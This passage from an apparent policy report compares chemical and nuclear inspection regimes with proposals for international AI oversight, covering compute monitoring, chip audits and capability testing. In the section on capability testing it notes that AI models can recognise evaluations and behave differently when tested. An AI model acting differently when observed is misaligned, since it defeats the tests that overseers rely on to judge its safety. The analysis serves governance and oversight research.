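| Unlisted organic chemicals | Methanol, a solvent and fuel | Those making over 200 tonnes a year |

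Companies report their production to a national authority, and the government sends the OPCW a yearly declaration. When the OPCW picks a plant to inspect, it gives the government 48 hours' notice if the plant handles Schedule 2 chemicals and five days' notice if it handles Schedule 3 or unlisted chemicals. The inspectors compare the plant and its records with the declaration and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals. At a Schedule 3 or unlisted plant, they normally have 24 hours. Managers may cover equipment or withhold papers that have nothing to do with the Convention. The American Chemical Society describes these visits as cooperative, since the inspectors are there to verify a declaration.

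Such checks can miss undeclared weapons, as they did in Syria. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, declared 26 sites and gave up its declared stockpile, and by 2016 outsiders thought the programme was gone, according to the Stockholm research institute SIPRI. OPCW staff doubted the declaration for years but could not resolve their doubts while Bashar al-Assad ruled. The United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons* reports that after his fall in December 2024, the OPCW received information that more than 100 other sites may have been involved. Inspectors then found dozens of undeclared munitions, according to Guldogan (2026), in *UN hails major breakthrough in efforts to eliminate Syria's chemical weapons legacy*. As in Iraq in 1991, inspectors got the access they needed only after political circumstances changed.

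Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention lets members act on such suspicions. A member can ask the 41-state Executive Council to clarify a doubt, and can request a special session of all members if the doubt remains after 60 days. It can also demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, declared or not. The accused state has no right to refuse, and the Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours.

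No member had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). The United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations in the Convention's early years without using the procedure. An accuser may have to reveal its intelligence and risks a retaliatory request. It also risks embarrassment if the inspectors find nothing, which is quite possible because the host can keep them outside the site for up to 108 hours after they enter the country. The threat of a challenge inspection may still deter some cheating, but there is no good way to measure that.

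After so many years without a request, governments have also neglected to prepare for one. By the end of May 2025, 51 members had not told the OPCW where a team could enter the country, and 107 had not told it which radio frequencies the team could use.

### Speed: the Novichok amendment

On 4 March 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents developed in the Soviet Union. Britain blames Russia, which denies responsibility. A local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died that July after handling the discarded poison. The schedules did not list Novichoks.

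The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two groups of these chemicals in October 2018, and Russia followed with its own proposal. On 27 November 2019 the Conference of the States Parties, in which all members sit, adopted both proposals. They added four entries to Schedule 1, three for Novichok agents and one for another class of nerve agent. The entries took effect on 7 June 2020 and were the first additions to the schedules since the Convention began.

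The response time was therefore 826 days, or two years and three months. Reaching agreement took 633 days, and most of the remaining 193 were a 180-day waiting period that the Convention requires. At the recent pace, the leading AI model would change about 17 times in 826 days.

This was still much faster than the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which took more than six years to bind even its first state. The Convention has a simplified procedure for technical changes to its annexes, so no parliament had to ratify the new entries, and they became binding on every member on the same day.

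The record looks worse if measured from an earlier date. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked on the Soviet programme, published structures for Novichok agents in a 2008 book, more than eleven years before the schedules changed. The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, 25 independent specialists who advise the Director-General on new chemistry, considered the subject for the 2013 review conference and concluded that it had too little information to comment on whether the agents existed. The Board can only advise, and a change to the schedules needs a proposal from a member state. Governments knew more than they shared, and leaked cables from 2009 show the US government telling its diplomats to avoid the topic. Governments did have a respectable reason for silence, since would-be poisoners could learn what to make from a public list of new nerve agents.

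The Salisbury attack in March 2018 was already a use of chemical weapons under the general-purpose criterion, even though the agent was not yet on the schedules. Adding new entries still left gaps. On 20 August 2020, 74 days after those entries took effect, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny collapsed on a flight. Laboratories working for the OPCW found a nerve agent that resembled the new entries but was not among them. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* repeats Britain's view that Russia very probably killed him in 2024 with epibatidine, a toxin first found in frogs. Epibatidine is not on any schedule either, but using it to kill is still illegal.

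Listing a chemical still matters because it creates duties that inspectors can check. Since June 2020, laboratories that make small amounts of a Novichok for defensive research have had to declare them as a Schedule 1 chemical. The one-tonne limit and the strict rules on transfers have also applied.

The general-purpose criterion has its own weakness, because people can argue about purpose. In October 2002 Russian forces pumped an opioid gas into a Moscow theatre to end a siege, and it killed more than 120 hostages. The Convention permits some chemicals for law enforcement, and members disagreed about whether that exception covered such gases. The Conference decided only in December 2021 that the exception did not cover spraying chemicals that act on the central nervous system.

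For AI, a comparable rule might forbid developers from releasing any model that gives substantial help in making a biological weapon, and leave the list of tests to technical staff. The rule would then cover a new kind of model immediately, even if the tests were out of date. There would probably be a dispute over what counts as substantial help, much like the one over the Moscow gas.

### Resourcing: 210 inspections for some 5,000 sites

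In November 2025, the OPCW's members adopted a budget of €82.9 million for 2026 and €82.0 million for 2027 (OPCW 2025). Verification accounts for €33.2 million of the 2026 total, or 40 per cent. The organisation employs about 500 people.

The same decision provides for 210 industry inspections in 2026 and 241 in 2027, the normal number before the pandemic. The American Chemical Society reports that members had declared more than 5,000 industrial sites by 2014. If the number is still about 5,000, inspectors will visit about 4 per cent of them in 2026, a rate of one visit per site every 24 years on average. Inspectors visit the most dangerous plants far more often than that, but a maker of unlisted chemicals may go decades without a visit.

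Members are reluctant to pay for more inspections. In *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025), India praised the OPCW for keeping to zero nominal growth, which does not adjust the budget for inflation, but also urged it to return to 241 inspections.

The OPCW could not rely on its members to pay even the budget they had approved for 2026. In November Director-General Sabrina Dallafior told them that a quarter of the year's budget was missing and an €8 million reserve was exhausted, according to Reuters' *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026). She said operations would pause in December, including deployments to Syria, where newly found weapons await destruction. Greg Koblentz, an American weapons expert, told Reuters that the United States had paid only 20 per cent of its €17 million contribution by October. The unpaid €13.6 million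 would account for about two thirds of the shortfall. One member's late payment was enough to interrupt the work, and the planned return to 241 inspections in 2027 now looks doubtful.

The OPCW also loses staff because its members decided in 2003 to limit most of them to seven years' service, partly to prevent a permanent bureaucracy. Such a limit can reduce capture, because inspectors have less time to grow too close to the companies they inspect. But inspectors must then look for their next employer while they are still inspecting, and the OPCW keeps losing experienced staff. In its July 2025 update, the OPCW complained that the rule makes it hard to keep the right mix of specialists and affects training as well as inspections.

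Its members have since relaxed the limit. In November 2024 they allowed the Director-General to rehire former inspectors, which the OPCW says has noticeably improved its work. In March 2025 they also allowed the Director-General to open other posts to rehiring for a second seven-year term in exceptional cases. An AI overseer would have even more reason to avoid a strict limit because qualified testers are so scarce.

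### Independence: the removal of José Bustani

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the OPCW's first Director-General in 1997. Its members reappointed him in 2000, a year before his term was due to end. In 2002 the United States campaigned to remove him, accusing him of mismanagement and of acting without consulting members. Bustani believed the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the Convention. That would have sent inspectors there while the United States was making its case for war. The OPCW did have financial problems at the time, partly because members had paid late.

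A no-confidence motion against Bustani failed in the Executive Council in March 2002. The United States then called a special session of the Conference, which dismissed him on 22 April by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. Abstentions did not count toward the required two-thirds majority, so about a third of the membership was enough to remove him in the middle of his term.

Bustani complained to the International Labour Organization's tribunal, which hears employment disputes for many international bodies. He argued that "lack of confidence" was too vague a ground and that the Conference had bowed to political pressure, according to the Brazilian legal site Migalhas. In July 2003 the tribunal set aside the dismissal and ordered the OPCW to pay his salary for the rest of his term, plus €50,000 in damages. It reasoned that if members could dismiss the head of an organisation at will, the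 organisation's officials would be exposed to political pressure. The legal commentary *Casenote* notes that it was unusual for an employment tribunal to overturn a decision by an organisation's full membership.

Bustani did not return to office, and by the time of the ruling his successor had been in the post for almost a year. The ruling makes a similar dismissal legally riskier, but it cannot stop governments from removing a Director-General they want to replace.

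### The power to name attackers

For its first two decades the OPCW could establish that someone had used a chemical weapon, but it did not name the culprit. In Syria, a joint team with the United Nations had that job until Russia vetoed the renewal of its mandate in late 2017. Britain then called a special session of the OPCW's members. On 27 June 2018 they voted 82 to 24 to have the organisation identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Russia, Iran and Syria were among those who voted against.

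Russia still contests that decision. Its representative, Vladimir Tarabrin, told the Executive Council in October 2025 that any attempt at attribution "goes beyond the mandate of the Convention" (TASS's *OPCW has no right to identify users of chemical weapons* (2025)). Russia holds that only the Security Council, where it has a veto, may assign blame. The objection has some basis, because the Convention does not expressly create an attribution team. But the Convention's rules for investigating alleged use require inspectors to report any information that might identify a weapon's origin, and the Conference is responsible for promoting the treaty's purpose.

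The new team reported in April 2020 that it had reasonable grounds to hold Syrian government forces responsible for attacks in March 2017. OPCW staff had never before formally accused a member of using chemical weapons, as Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* notes. A year later the Conference suspended some of Syria's rights, including its vote. The team has also blamed Islamic State for an attack, which counts against the charge that it was set up only to accuse one side. Russia still accuses OPCW staff of forging part of their report on a 2018 attack in Douma. Two former inspectors disputed that report, but an OPCW-commissioned inquiry found that they had not seen all the evidence.

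No state has a permanent seat or a veto on the Executive Council, and Russia has failed to win election to it since 2023. In November 2026 Russia received 46 votes, against 117 for Poland and 111 for Estonia, according to TASS's *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote* (2026). These rules protect the Council from obstruction by one large power, but a government without a seat has less reason to accept its decisions.

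In 2025, Ukraine asked for a team like the one for Syria to investigate Russian attacks (CBW Magazine, 2025). In November 2026, when the OPCW was about to suspend operations for lack of money, Britain was still urging other members to support an investigation that would name those responsible.

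## How much of the nuclear model carries over to AI

Sam Altman has cited the IAEA as a model for AI since at least 2023, but his proposal has changed considerably. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), he, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts", meaning projects to build AI far beyond human ability. An international authority would oversee any project above a set level of capability or compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, and restrict how widely companies deployed their systems. Companies could voluntarily adopt parts of the scheme first, and individual countries could follow.

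Altman was vaguer at the Delhi summit in February 2026. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* (2026), he said the world "may need something like the IAEA" to coordinate between countries and respond quickly to change, but he did not mention inspections. He also warned that centralising AI in one company or country "could lead to ruin".

By the summer Altman wanted a single country to take the lead. On 17 June the leaders of the G7, a group of large industrial democracies, had lunch with the heads of several AI companies in Évian, France. Altman suggested a forum to set global standards for advanced models, possibly under American leadership, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, told reporters afterwards that such standards could help countries keep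 their access to frontier models. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the idea to the Financial Stability Board, which he once chaired and which coordinates national financial regulators but cannot bind them.

Altman set out the plan in the Financial Times on 1 July. His "US-led international forum" would establish accepted standards and provide impartial analysis of models' capabilities and risks. It would also make the technology available to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules". SiliconANGLE reported that participants would include government representatives and independent technical experts. Two weeks later, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) described federal legislation as the foundation for this international effort. Neither account describes a forum with its own inspectors.

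| | IAEA | 2023 proposal | 2026 forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership | A board of 35 states, none with a veto | An international authority | The United States |
| Verification | Accounting, inspection and surveillance | Inspections, audits and tests | Expert analysis |
| What members gain | Help with civil nuclear technology | Not specified | Access to frontier models |
| Response to a breach | Report to the Security Council | Limits on deployment | Loss of access, by implication |

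The offer of access has a precedent in the nuclear system, where most states accept inspection partly in return for the civil nuclear technology promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It could persuade a country without its own frontier developer. The timing also helped Altman's case, because Washington had cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models the week before the lunch in Évian.

But most of the risk arises elsewhere. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a United Nations estimate that the United States has roughly 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China another 15 per cent. Altman also wants the forum to restrain the AI companies, but a promise of access to models gives it no power over the companies that supply them. For the American companies, that power would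 have to come from US law.

The case for copying the IAEA, as OpenAI suggested in 2023, assumes that the dangerous activity needs a scarce physical input, that inspectors can count that input, that states gain enough from the arrangement to let inspectors in, and that the agency can raise an alarm when something is wrong and someone will act on it.

### Chips in place of uranium

A state cannot build a nuclear weapon without plutonium or highly enriched uranium. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, Afina and Lewis (2023) argue that AI has no equivalent to these materials. They accept that training a model can take heavy investment and supercomputers, but they regard AI as "essentially software-based and general-purpose" and therefore "difficult, if not impossible, to contain".

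Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, replies that although a finished model is intangible, training it takes vast quantities of chips and electricity. Training GPT-4 required about 10,000 times as much computation as training GPT-2, and Belfield considers another jump of that size possible by 2030. Such a training run would need tens of millions of advanced chips and 5 gigawatts of power, as much as the largest nuclear plants produce.

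Chips also come from fewer suppliers than nuclear equipment does. By Belfield's count, each dual-use good that nuclear exporters control has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. The policy researcher Miles Brundage also thinks chips are much easier to monitor. "There is only one TSMC and one ASML", he writes in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*. TSMC is the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, and ASML is the Dutch company that builds the most advanced machines for printing them.

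Belfield concedes that his case would be much weaker if developers found far more efficient algorithms or could spread training over many small sites. Several governments have given extra scrutiny to training runs above 10^26 operations. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, which is a reasonable assumption, then after three years a developer could match the capability of a 10^26-operation run with a twenty-seventh of the compute, or about 4 × 10^24 operations, far below the threshold.

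The IAEA's significant quantity of plutonium stays at 8 kg from year to year. An AI agency would have to keep lowering its threshold and so watch more and more sites, or stop checking for capabilities that were once at the frontier. Stopping the checks might be acceptable for some cyberattacks, if defenders had fixed their software by then, but it would be much harder to accept for biological weapons.

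A more serious difficulty is that AI models can be copied. A model consists of its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Stealing a copy leaves the original in place, so the IAEA's formula for material unaccounted for would give zero after a theft. Brundage would have inspectors check that nobody carries weights out of a data centre on a thumb drive, but a thief can also send them over a network. Belfield wrote that in 2024 no AI company met even the third of five security levels defined by the research institute RAND. A company at that level could probably stop criminal gangs or disloyal employees.

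Both sides are therefore partly right. Controls on chips can limit who trains the next frontier model, but they do much less to stop the spread of one that already exists. Anyone who wants to run a copy for millions of users still needs a lot of hardware, however. An agency that relied on chip controls would have to intervene before or during training, as Belfield recommends. It could control little once a company had published a model's weights.

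### What an inspector can count

Chips should be easier to account for than the dissolved plutonium in a reprocessing plant. Each chip is a separate object that can carry a serial number, so inspectors could count chips much as they count fuel assemblies.

Belfield describes a proposal by the researcher Yonadav Shavit for detecting the secret use of chips. An auditor sends a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips. If a chip does not respond in time, it may be in use for an undeclared training run. The auditor learns nothing about the content of the computation, which protects the company's secrets.

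Random checks of this kind can be powerful. Suppose an operator secretly uses 5 per cent of the chips in a data centre. If the auditor tests 60 chips, the chance of testing at least one of the secretly used chips is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95 per cent. If the operator uses only 1 per cent, the chance drops to 45 per cent, and the auditor has to test about 300 chips to raise it to 95 per cent again. By comparison, the annual accounts in the earlier example of a reprocessing plant had only a 14 per cent chance of revealing that 40 kg of plutonium was missing.

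These odds assume that an operator cannot fake a busy chip's answer and that the auditor has a complete list of chips. The second condition is harder to meet, as Iraq's undeclared buildings showed in 1991. A site that draws several gigawatts is difficult to hide from satellites and electricity companies, but it is not difficult to hide a hundred small ones. Advances in distributed training would therefore weaken the chip count as well as the threshold.

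Even a perfect count would show only how much computation a company could do, not what its models are capable of. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) considers this the central difference between the two fields. An inspector can weigh plutonium without being able to design a reactor, but to find out whether a model can plan a cyberattack, a tester has to get it to plan one. Success proves that the model has the ability, but failure may only mean that the tester prompted it badly, so tests cannot prove that a model lacks a capability.

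Unlike nuclear material, AI models can also behave differently when they are being tested. Rost cites research in which models recognised evaluations with up to 80 per cent accuracy.

Rost slightly overstates the problem in claiming that an inspector of capabilities must be as capable as the system under inspection, because people can often check work that they could not have done themselves. If a model breaks into a test network, the tester can see that it got in. The claim is much stronger when a test finds no dangerous capability, and a safety certificate depends on such negative results. An agency could reduce the problem with a margin of safety, for instance by requiring strict security for any model that comes close to a dangerous score. This would restrict some harmless models, and developers would complain.

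Brundage expects AI oversight to face the same "last mile" problem as nuclear inspection. Nuclear inspectors can track large-scale enrichment but have more trouble establishing whether a government has decided to build a bomb. An AI agency could probably track the ten largest data centres and the ten most capable models. It would struggle with the top hundred, and might never learn that a company had switched off a safety feature because it was slowing down automated research.

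Such a change might take hours or even seconds. The 2015 nuclear deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb, which left time for diplomacy. Brundage cautions that nobody knows whether the most dangerous steps in AI will be so quick. He suggests AI auditors, which could watch continuously and might match the skill of the models they inspect. But governments would then need some way to trust the auditor, and would face Rost's problem again.

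### A bargain that states accept

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that, like the IAEA, would help its members use the technology as well as monitor them. A separate treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would bar the export of advanced chips to any country whose regulation the agency had not certified. For countries that hope to build their own models, access to these chips is a stronger inducement than Altman's, because they cannot train frontier models without them.

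Inducements may not be enough if governments disagree about the danger. Stewart (2023) argues in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* that states act together only once there is "consensus around the credibility and definition of a global challenge". Wasil (2024) points out in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* that the use of nuclear weapons in the Second World War made their danger obvious. In June 2023, Afina and Lewis found "no hard scientific evidence" of a catastrophic risk from AI and worried that speculation was distracting from harms already under way.

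Belfield answered in 2024 that the leading governments already agreed frontier AI could threaten national security, and that testing would supply evidence on the points where they disagreed. Events since then have largely supported him on cyberattacks. The surge in disclosed software vulnerabilities after Claude Mythos Preview gave governments much more concrete evidence than they had in 2023. Whether AI could destroy humanity is still in dispute, but an agency could begin work without agreement on that. Brundage thinks most governments could accept a short list of minimum rules, since hardly anyone wants AI to escape control or make biological weapons easy to produce.

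Countries that face a shared danger may still reject a scheme they consider unfair. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several discuss the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to give an international body control over all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it. In one of the reviewed works, Boudreaux and colleagues attribute the rejection to a fear that the plan would make American dominance permanent. They expect rivals to distrust any AI scheme that locks in one country's lead. In their account, the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after each superpower was vulnerable to the other's weapons and both wanted to keep more countries from acquiring them.

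China could raise the Soviet objection against Altman's forum. The United States would lead it, American companies would supply most of the models, and members that broke rules Washington had helped to write could lose access. A forum of democracies might still be worthwhile, because common tests would spare companies from repeating the same work in each allied country. But it would not be equivalent to the IAEA, whose members include the United States, Russia and China.

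Hatz defends the analogy by arguing that people can learn from a precedent even where it does not fit. The failure of the Baruch Plan, for example, is more instructive for Altman's forum than the success of the IAEA.

Time is a further obstacle. Belfield accepts that his institutions may take years or decades to build, and takes encouragement from the IAEA's modest beginnings, when its rules covered only small reactors. The nuclear system could start slowly because few countries were able to build a bomb. AI institutions may have less time, since the leading model will change about 74 times in a decade if it keeps changing every seven weeks.

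### An alarm that somebody answers

Wasil examined how the IAEA and the chemical weapons inspectorate dealt with Iran, Syria and Russia. He concluded that both provide valuable facts but depend on powerful governments to act on them. The United States left the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, and Russia's support for Syria blocked stronger penalties in the Security Council. Wasil still supports verification. He thinks an AI agreement should buy time for safety research, perhaps a few decades, so it could be useful without being permanent.

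Brundage, who supports an IAEA for AI, draws a similar lesson from the attacks on Iran. He writes that hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main findings about the country's nuclear programme, yet "bombs are still falling". He thinks an AI agency might be necessary but would not tell governments what to do about a country that refused to follow the rules.

Some critics go further and say that the IAEA has already failed. Belfield disagrees, citing assessments that credit it with building agreement on safeguards and catching violations. He adds that 178 of the 193 UN members belong to it, but this is weak evidence because membership alone does not oblige a state to accept inspectors. He also wrote before the IAEA lost access to Iran's bombed sites. Afina and Lewis reject the nuclear model for AI, but they rated the agency's record more highly than many people would today. They called its safeguards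 extraordinarily successful, with Iraq in the 1980s as the exception.

An AI agency would have a harder time than the IAEA getting the UN Security Council to respond to a breach. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, and both countries have a veto in the Council, so it could punish a breach by one of those companies only if the company's own government allowed it.

Chip suppliers could impose an embargo without the Council. It would not disable the chips a developer already had, but chips go out of date within a few years, and a developer that could not replace them would fall behind. An embargo would be effective against a small country that buys all its hardware abroad, but less effective against China, which is developing its own chips. It is hard to imagine anyone using one against the United States.

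### Borrowing the method instead of the agency

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) examines which of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate a state's nuclear programme would work for AI. She takes no position on whether the world needs an IAEA for AI. The agency compares the state's reports, its own inspectors' findings, and other sources such as news, trade data and scientific papers, so a false declaration has to agree with many other records to go unnoticed.

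Krawec discusses three tools in detail and judges a public database the most practical. It would be modelled on one in Vienna that automatically collects articles, official documents and social media posts twice a day. Analysts then spend between five minutes and an hour a day confirming or discarding the items. Independent researchers could build a version for AI without anyone's permission. She rates voluntary reporting by companies, beyond what they already publish about new models, as moderately feasible. She ranks a full inventory of the hardware in each data centre last, because only an authority with legal powers could demand it.

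She ranks the tools in almost the reverse order of how much each can prove. Inventories are the foundation of nuclear safeguards, while the database contains only what somebody has chosen to publish or failed to hide. It could still reveal contradictions, for example between a company's account of its training runs and its chip purchases. But it could not replace inspections, just as satellite images have not replaced them in Iran.

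### Certifying countries instead of companies

In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organisation that would certify jurisdictions, whereas Belfield's agency would monitor companies and data centres and might inspect them itself. The organisation would check whether a country had adequate rules for AI and enforced them, and would leave the inspection of companies to that country's regulator. States could then refuse to import products that rely on AI from an uncertified country, or to sell that country advanced chips. Belfield regards the two designs as points on a spectrum.

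The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits whether each government can supervise its own airlines, rather than inspecting the airlines itself. In 2015 ICAO publicly flagged serious weaknesses in Thailand's aviation authority. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and in December the United States barred them from starting new services there. ICAO has no power to ground an aircraft, but its findings gave other governments a reason to restrict Thai airlines. The International Maritime Organization likewise sets rules for shipping and leaves enforcement to states.

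Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) cites a similar example, the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to combat money laundering. Countries that ignore its standards can end up on a blacklist, which makes banks elsewhere reluctant to deal with them. The commentary urges the G7 to accept the AI companies' offer of common standards only if enforcement is comparable and governments and civil society take part.

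Certification is attractive for AI because international staff would examine regulators instead of models, and so would need far less access to trade secrets. A national regulator could also update its tests without waiting for a treaty. But it would still have to test capabilities with the same imperfect methods, so certification does not solve Rost's problem.

A good national system can also fail in a particular case. The United States had done well in ICAO's audits, yet its aviation authority left much of the safety assessment of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The threat of exclusion works best on countries that depend on larger markets. Thailand had to take the threat seriously, but an AI organisation would mainly need to influence the two countries that hold 90 per cent of the computing power of the largest supercomputers.

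### What governments have set up by late 2026

Belfield expected an agency to grow out of the government institutes that test AI models and the international summits on AI safety. The institutes would first evaluate models together, the summits would turn the institutes' methods into common safeguards, and monitoring and inspections would follow. This has not gone to plan. Rost reports that the institutes' network has weakened since the United States withdrew from commitments to joint testing. Brookings (2026) reports that the agenda at the Delhi summit moved from safety towards adoption and development. It expects Washington to accept voluntary cooperation but oppose formal global structures.

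Several other bodies now exist, but none of them has inspectors.

| Body | Participants | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All 193 UN members, with companies and researchers | Discussion, in July 2026 and again in May 2027 |
| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts | Yearly reports on the evidence |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 38 signatories, including China and Russia | Sharing technology, aligning national strategies |
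| Pax Silica | 24 signatories, led by the United States | Securing supplies of chips and minerals |
| Super Intelligence Dialogue | The United States and China | Exchanging test methods, reporting incidents |

The UN panel resembles the climate science body that Afina and Lewis recommended as a model. The panel's co-chairs declined to make policy recommendations in the first report, arguing that this would politicise their evidence. In the consultations before the Global Dialogue, governments' top priority was help with building their own AI capacity, while most other groups put safety first. The promise of access to AI may therefore appeal to governments more than inspection does.

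China makes a similar promise. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that 29 countries signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) names Brazil, Indonesia and Ethiopia among them and reports Xi Jinping's pledge of 5,000 training places over five years. Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) reports 38 signatories by late November and lists joint research, education and the use of AI in industry and medicine among the organisation's tasks.

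At WAICO's first summit, held in Beijing in November, Iran proposed a department for AI ethics, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. Iran had agreed in August to join WAICO, while it was keeping the IAEA out of its bombed nuclear sites. None of WAICO's reported tasks would oblige Iran to admit inspectors of any kind.

No G7 or EU country was among WAICO's 29 founders, according to The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club*. UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization* reports that China's ambassador in Washington invited the United States to join, and describes WAICO as a rival to Pax Silica. Kazakhstan has joined both, becoming a partner in Pax Silica in June and a founding member of WAICO in July.

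The narrowest development, a dialogue between the United States and China, may also be the most promising for safety. In September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. They had also agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). Bessent added that their interests would not always coincide.

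Governments have set up a warning system quickly before. After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, members of the IAEA negotiated a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which took effect for the first states that October. This took six months, far less time than any of the agency's inspection rules took. The convention required states to report accidents that could affect their neighbours, but it gave nobody the right to inspect the site.

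## The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations: peer review by a private body

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspects American nuclear power plants on behalf of the companies that run them. It is a private body. No statute created it, and no supervisor approves its standards. A federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), also inspects the plants under its own rules. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, a presidential commission recommended INPO as a model for offshore drilling.

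### Why the utilities began to police each other

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained from the reactor. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. A similar valve had stuck open eighteen months earlier at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. The crew there stopped the leak in time, but the lesson never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

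The Three Mile Island accident released little radiation, but it turned the public and the regulators against the whole industry. The backlash hurt the industry's profits and slowed its expansion (Trout 2025, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*). An industry committee soon proposed a joint institute to deal with problems in plant operations, according to an account from the time in a National Academies volume. The utilities founded INPO in December 1979, nine months after the accident.

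Its first chairman, William Lee of Duke Power, explained the decision to the NRC the following March. He admitted that the utilities "had equated safety with compliance with regulation" and said they now understood how much they depended on one another (NRC transcript, *Progress, Status & Plans of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations*, 1980).

Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) gave this idea its best-known name. An accident at one plant could ruin even utilities that ran their own plants well, so they had a selfish reason to put pressure on careless operators. Drawing on more than a hundred interviews, Rees describes appalling safety practices before the accident and credits INPO with much of the change that followed.

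The utilities were also tied together financially. Federal law requires nuclear plant owners to carry private insurance for harm to the public, currently $500 million per site. If an accident costs more than that, all the other operators have to contribute. NRC's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the total available at more than $16 billion. An earlier version of this scheme was in force in 1979, but it had not led the utilities to inspect each other. The contributions are due only after an accident, and before Three Mile Island few executives seem to have expected one.

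### Two weeks at a plant

INPO's first president, Eugene Wilkinson, had been the first captain of the Nautilus, the first nuclear submarine, and had helped set up the navy's inspection teams. He wanted INPO to measure plants against the best practices in the industry, which he called "benchmarks of excellence", instead of a minimum standard. These benchmarks rise as the best plants improve, without anyone having to amend a regulation.

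INPO evaluates each plant about every two years, using a team of its own staff and engineers on loan from other utilities. The borrowed engineers bring recent experience of running a reactor and take home ideas from other plants. Wilkinson planned teams of six to eight people for visits of one to two weeks. Later teams were larger, and a visit now usually lasts about two weeks.

At the plant, the team watches operators and maintenance crews at work, reads procedures and checks the condition of the equipment. It also examines training, radiation control, emergency plans and the support the plant gets from company headquarters. The team discusses its findings with the plant's managers and then presents them to the company's chief executive.

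The plant receives a confidential report and a grade. A 1 is the best, and a 4 means significant operational problems. INPO does not publish the grades, but it shares them with the chief executives at a yearly conference. The head of a company with a poor grade has to face other executives whose businesses he is putting at risk.

An academy within INPO also accredits the programmes that train plant staff. Plants have to renew this accreditation every four years, according to *40 Years After Three Mile Island, Nuclear Plants Are Among the Safest*, by the industry's lobby group, NEI.

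### Embarrassment, premiums and the regulator

INPO cannot fine a company or close a reactor. Apart from embarrassment, its main source of pressure is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by its policyholders. The utilities set up NEIL in 1980 to pay for replacement electricity after an accident. Under the original plan, payments would begin six months after the accident, at $2 million a week for the first year and $1 million a week for the second. A utility could receive up to $156 million, for a premium of about $1.7 million a year per reactor.

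The founders wanted to make good standing with INPO a condition of this insurance, but their lawyers warned that this might violate antitrust law, so the first policies did not require it. Trout reports that a NEIL policy now requires INPO membership and that INPO's inspections affect the premium. A company would struggle to find another insurer, since NEIL provides essentially all property insurance for American nuclear utilities, according to *A.M. Best Affirms NEIL's Financial Strength and Issuer Credit Ratings*.

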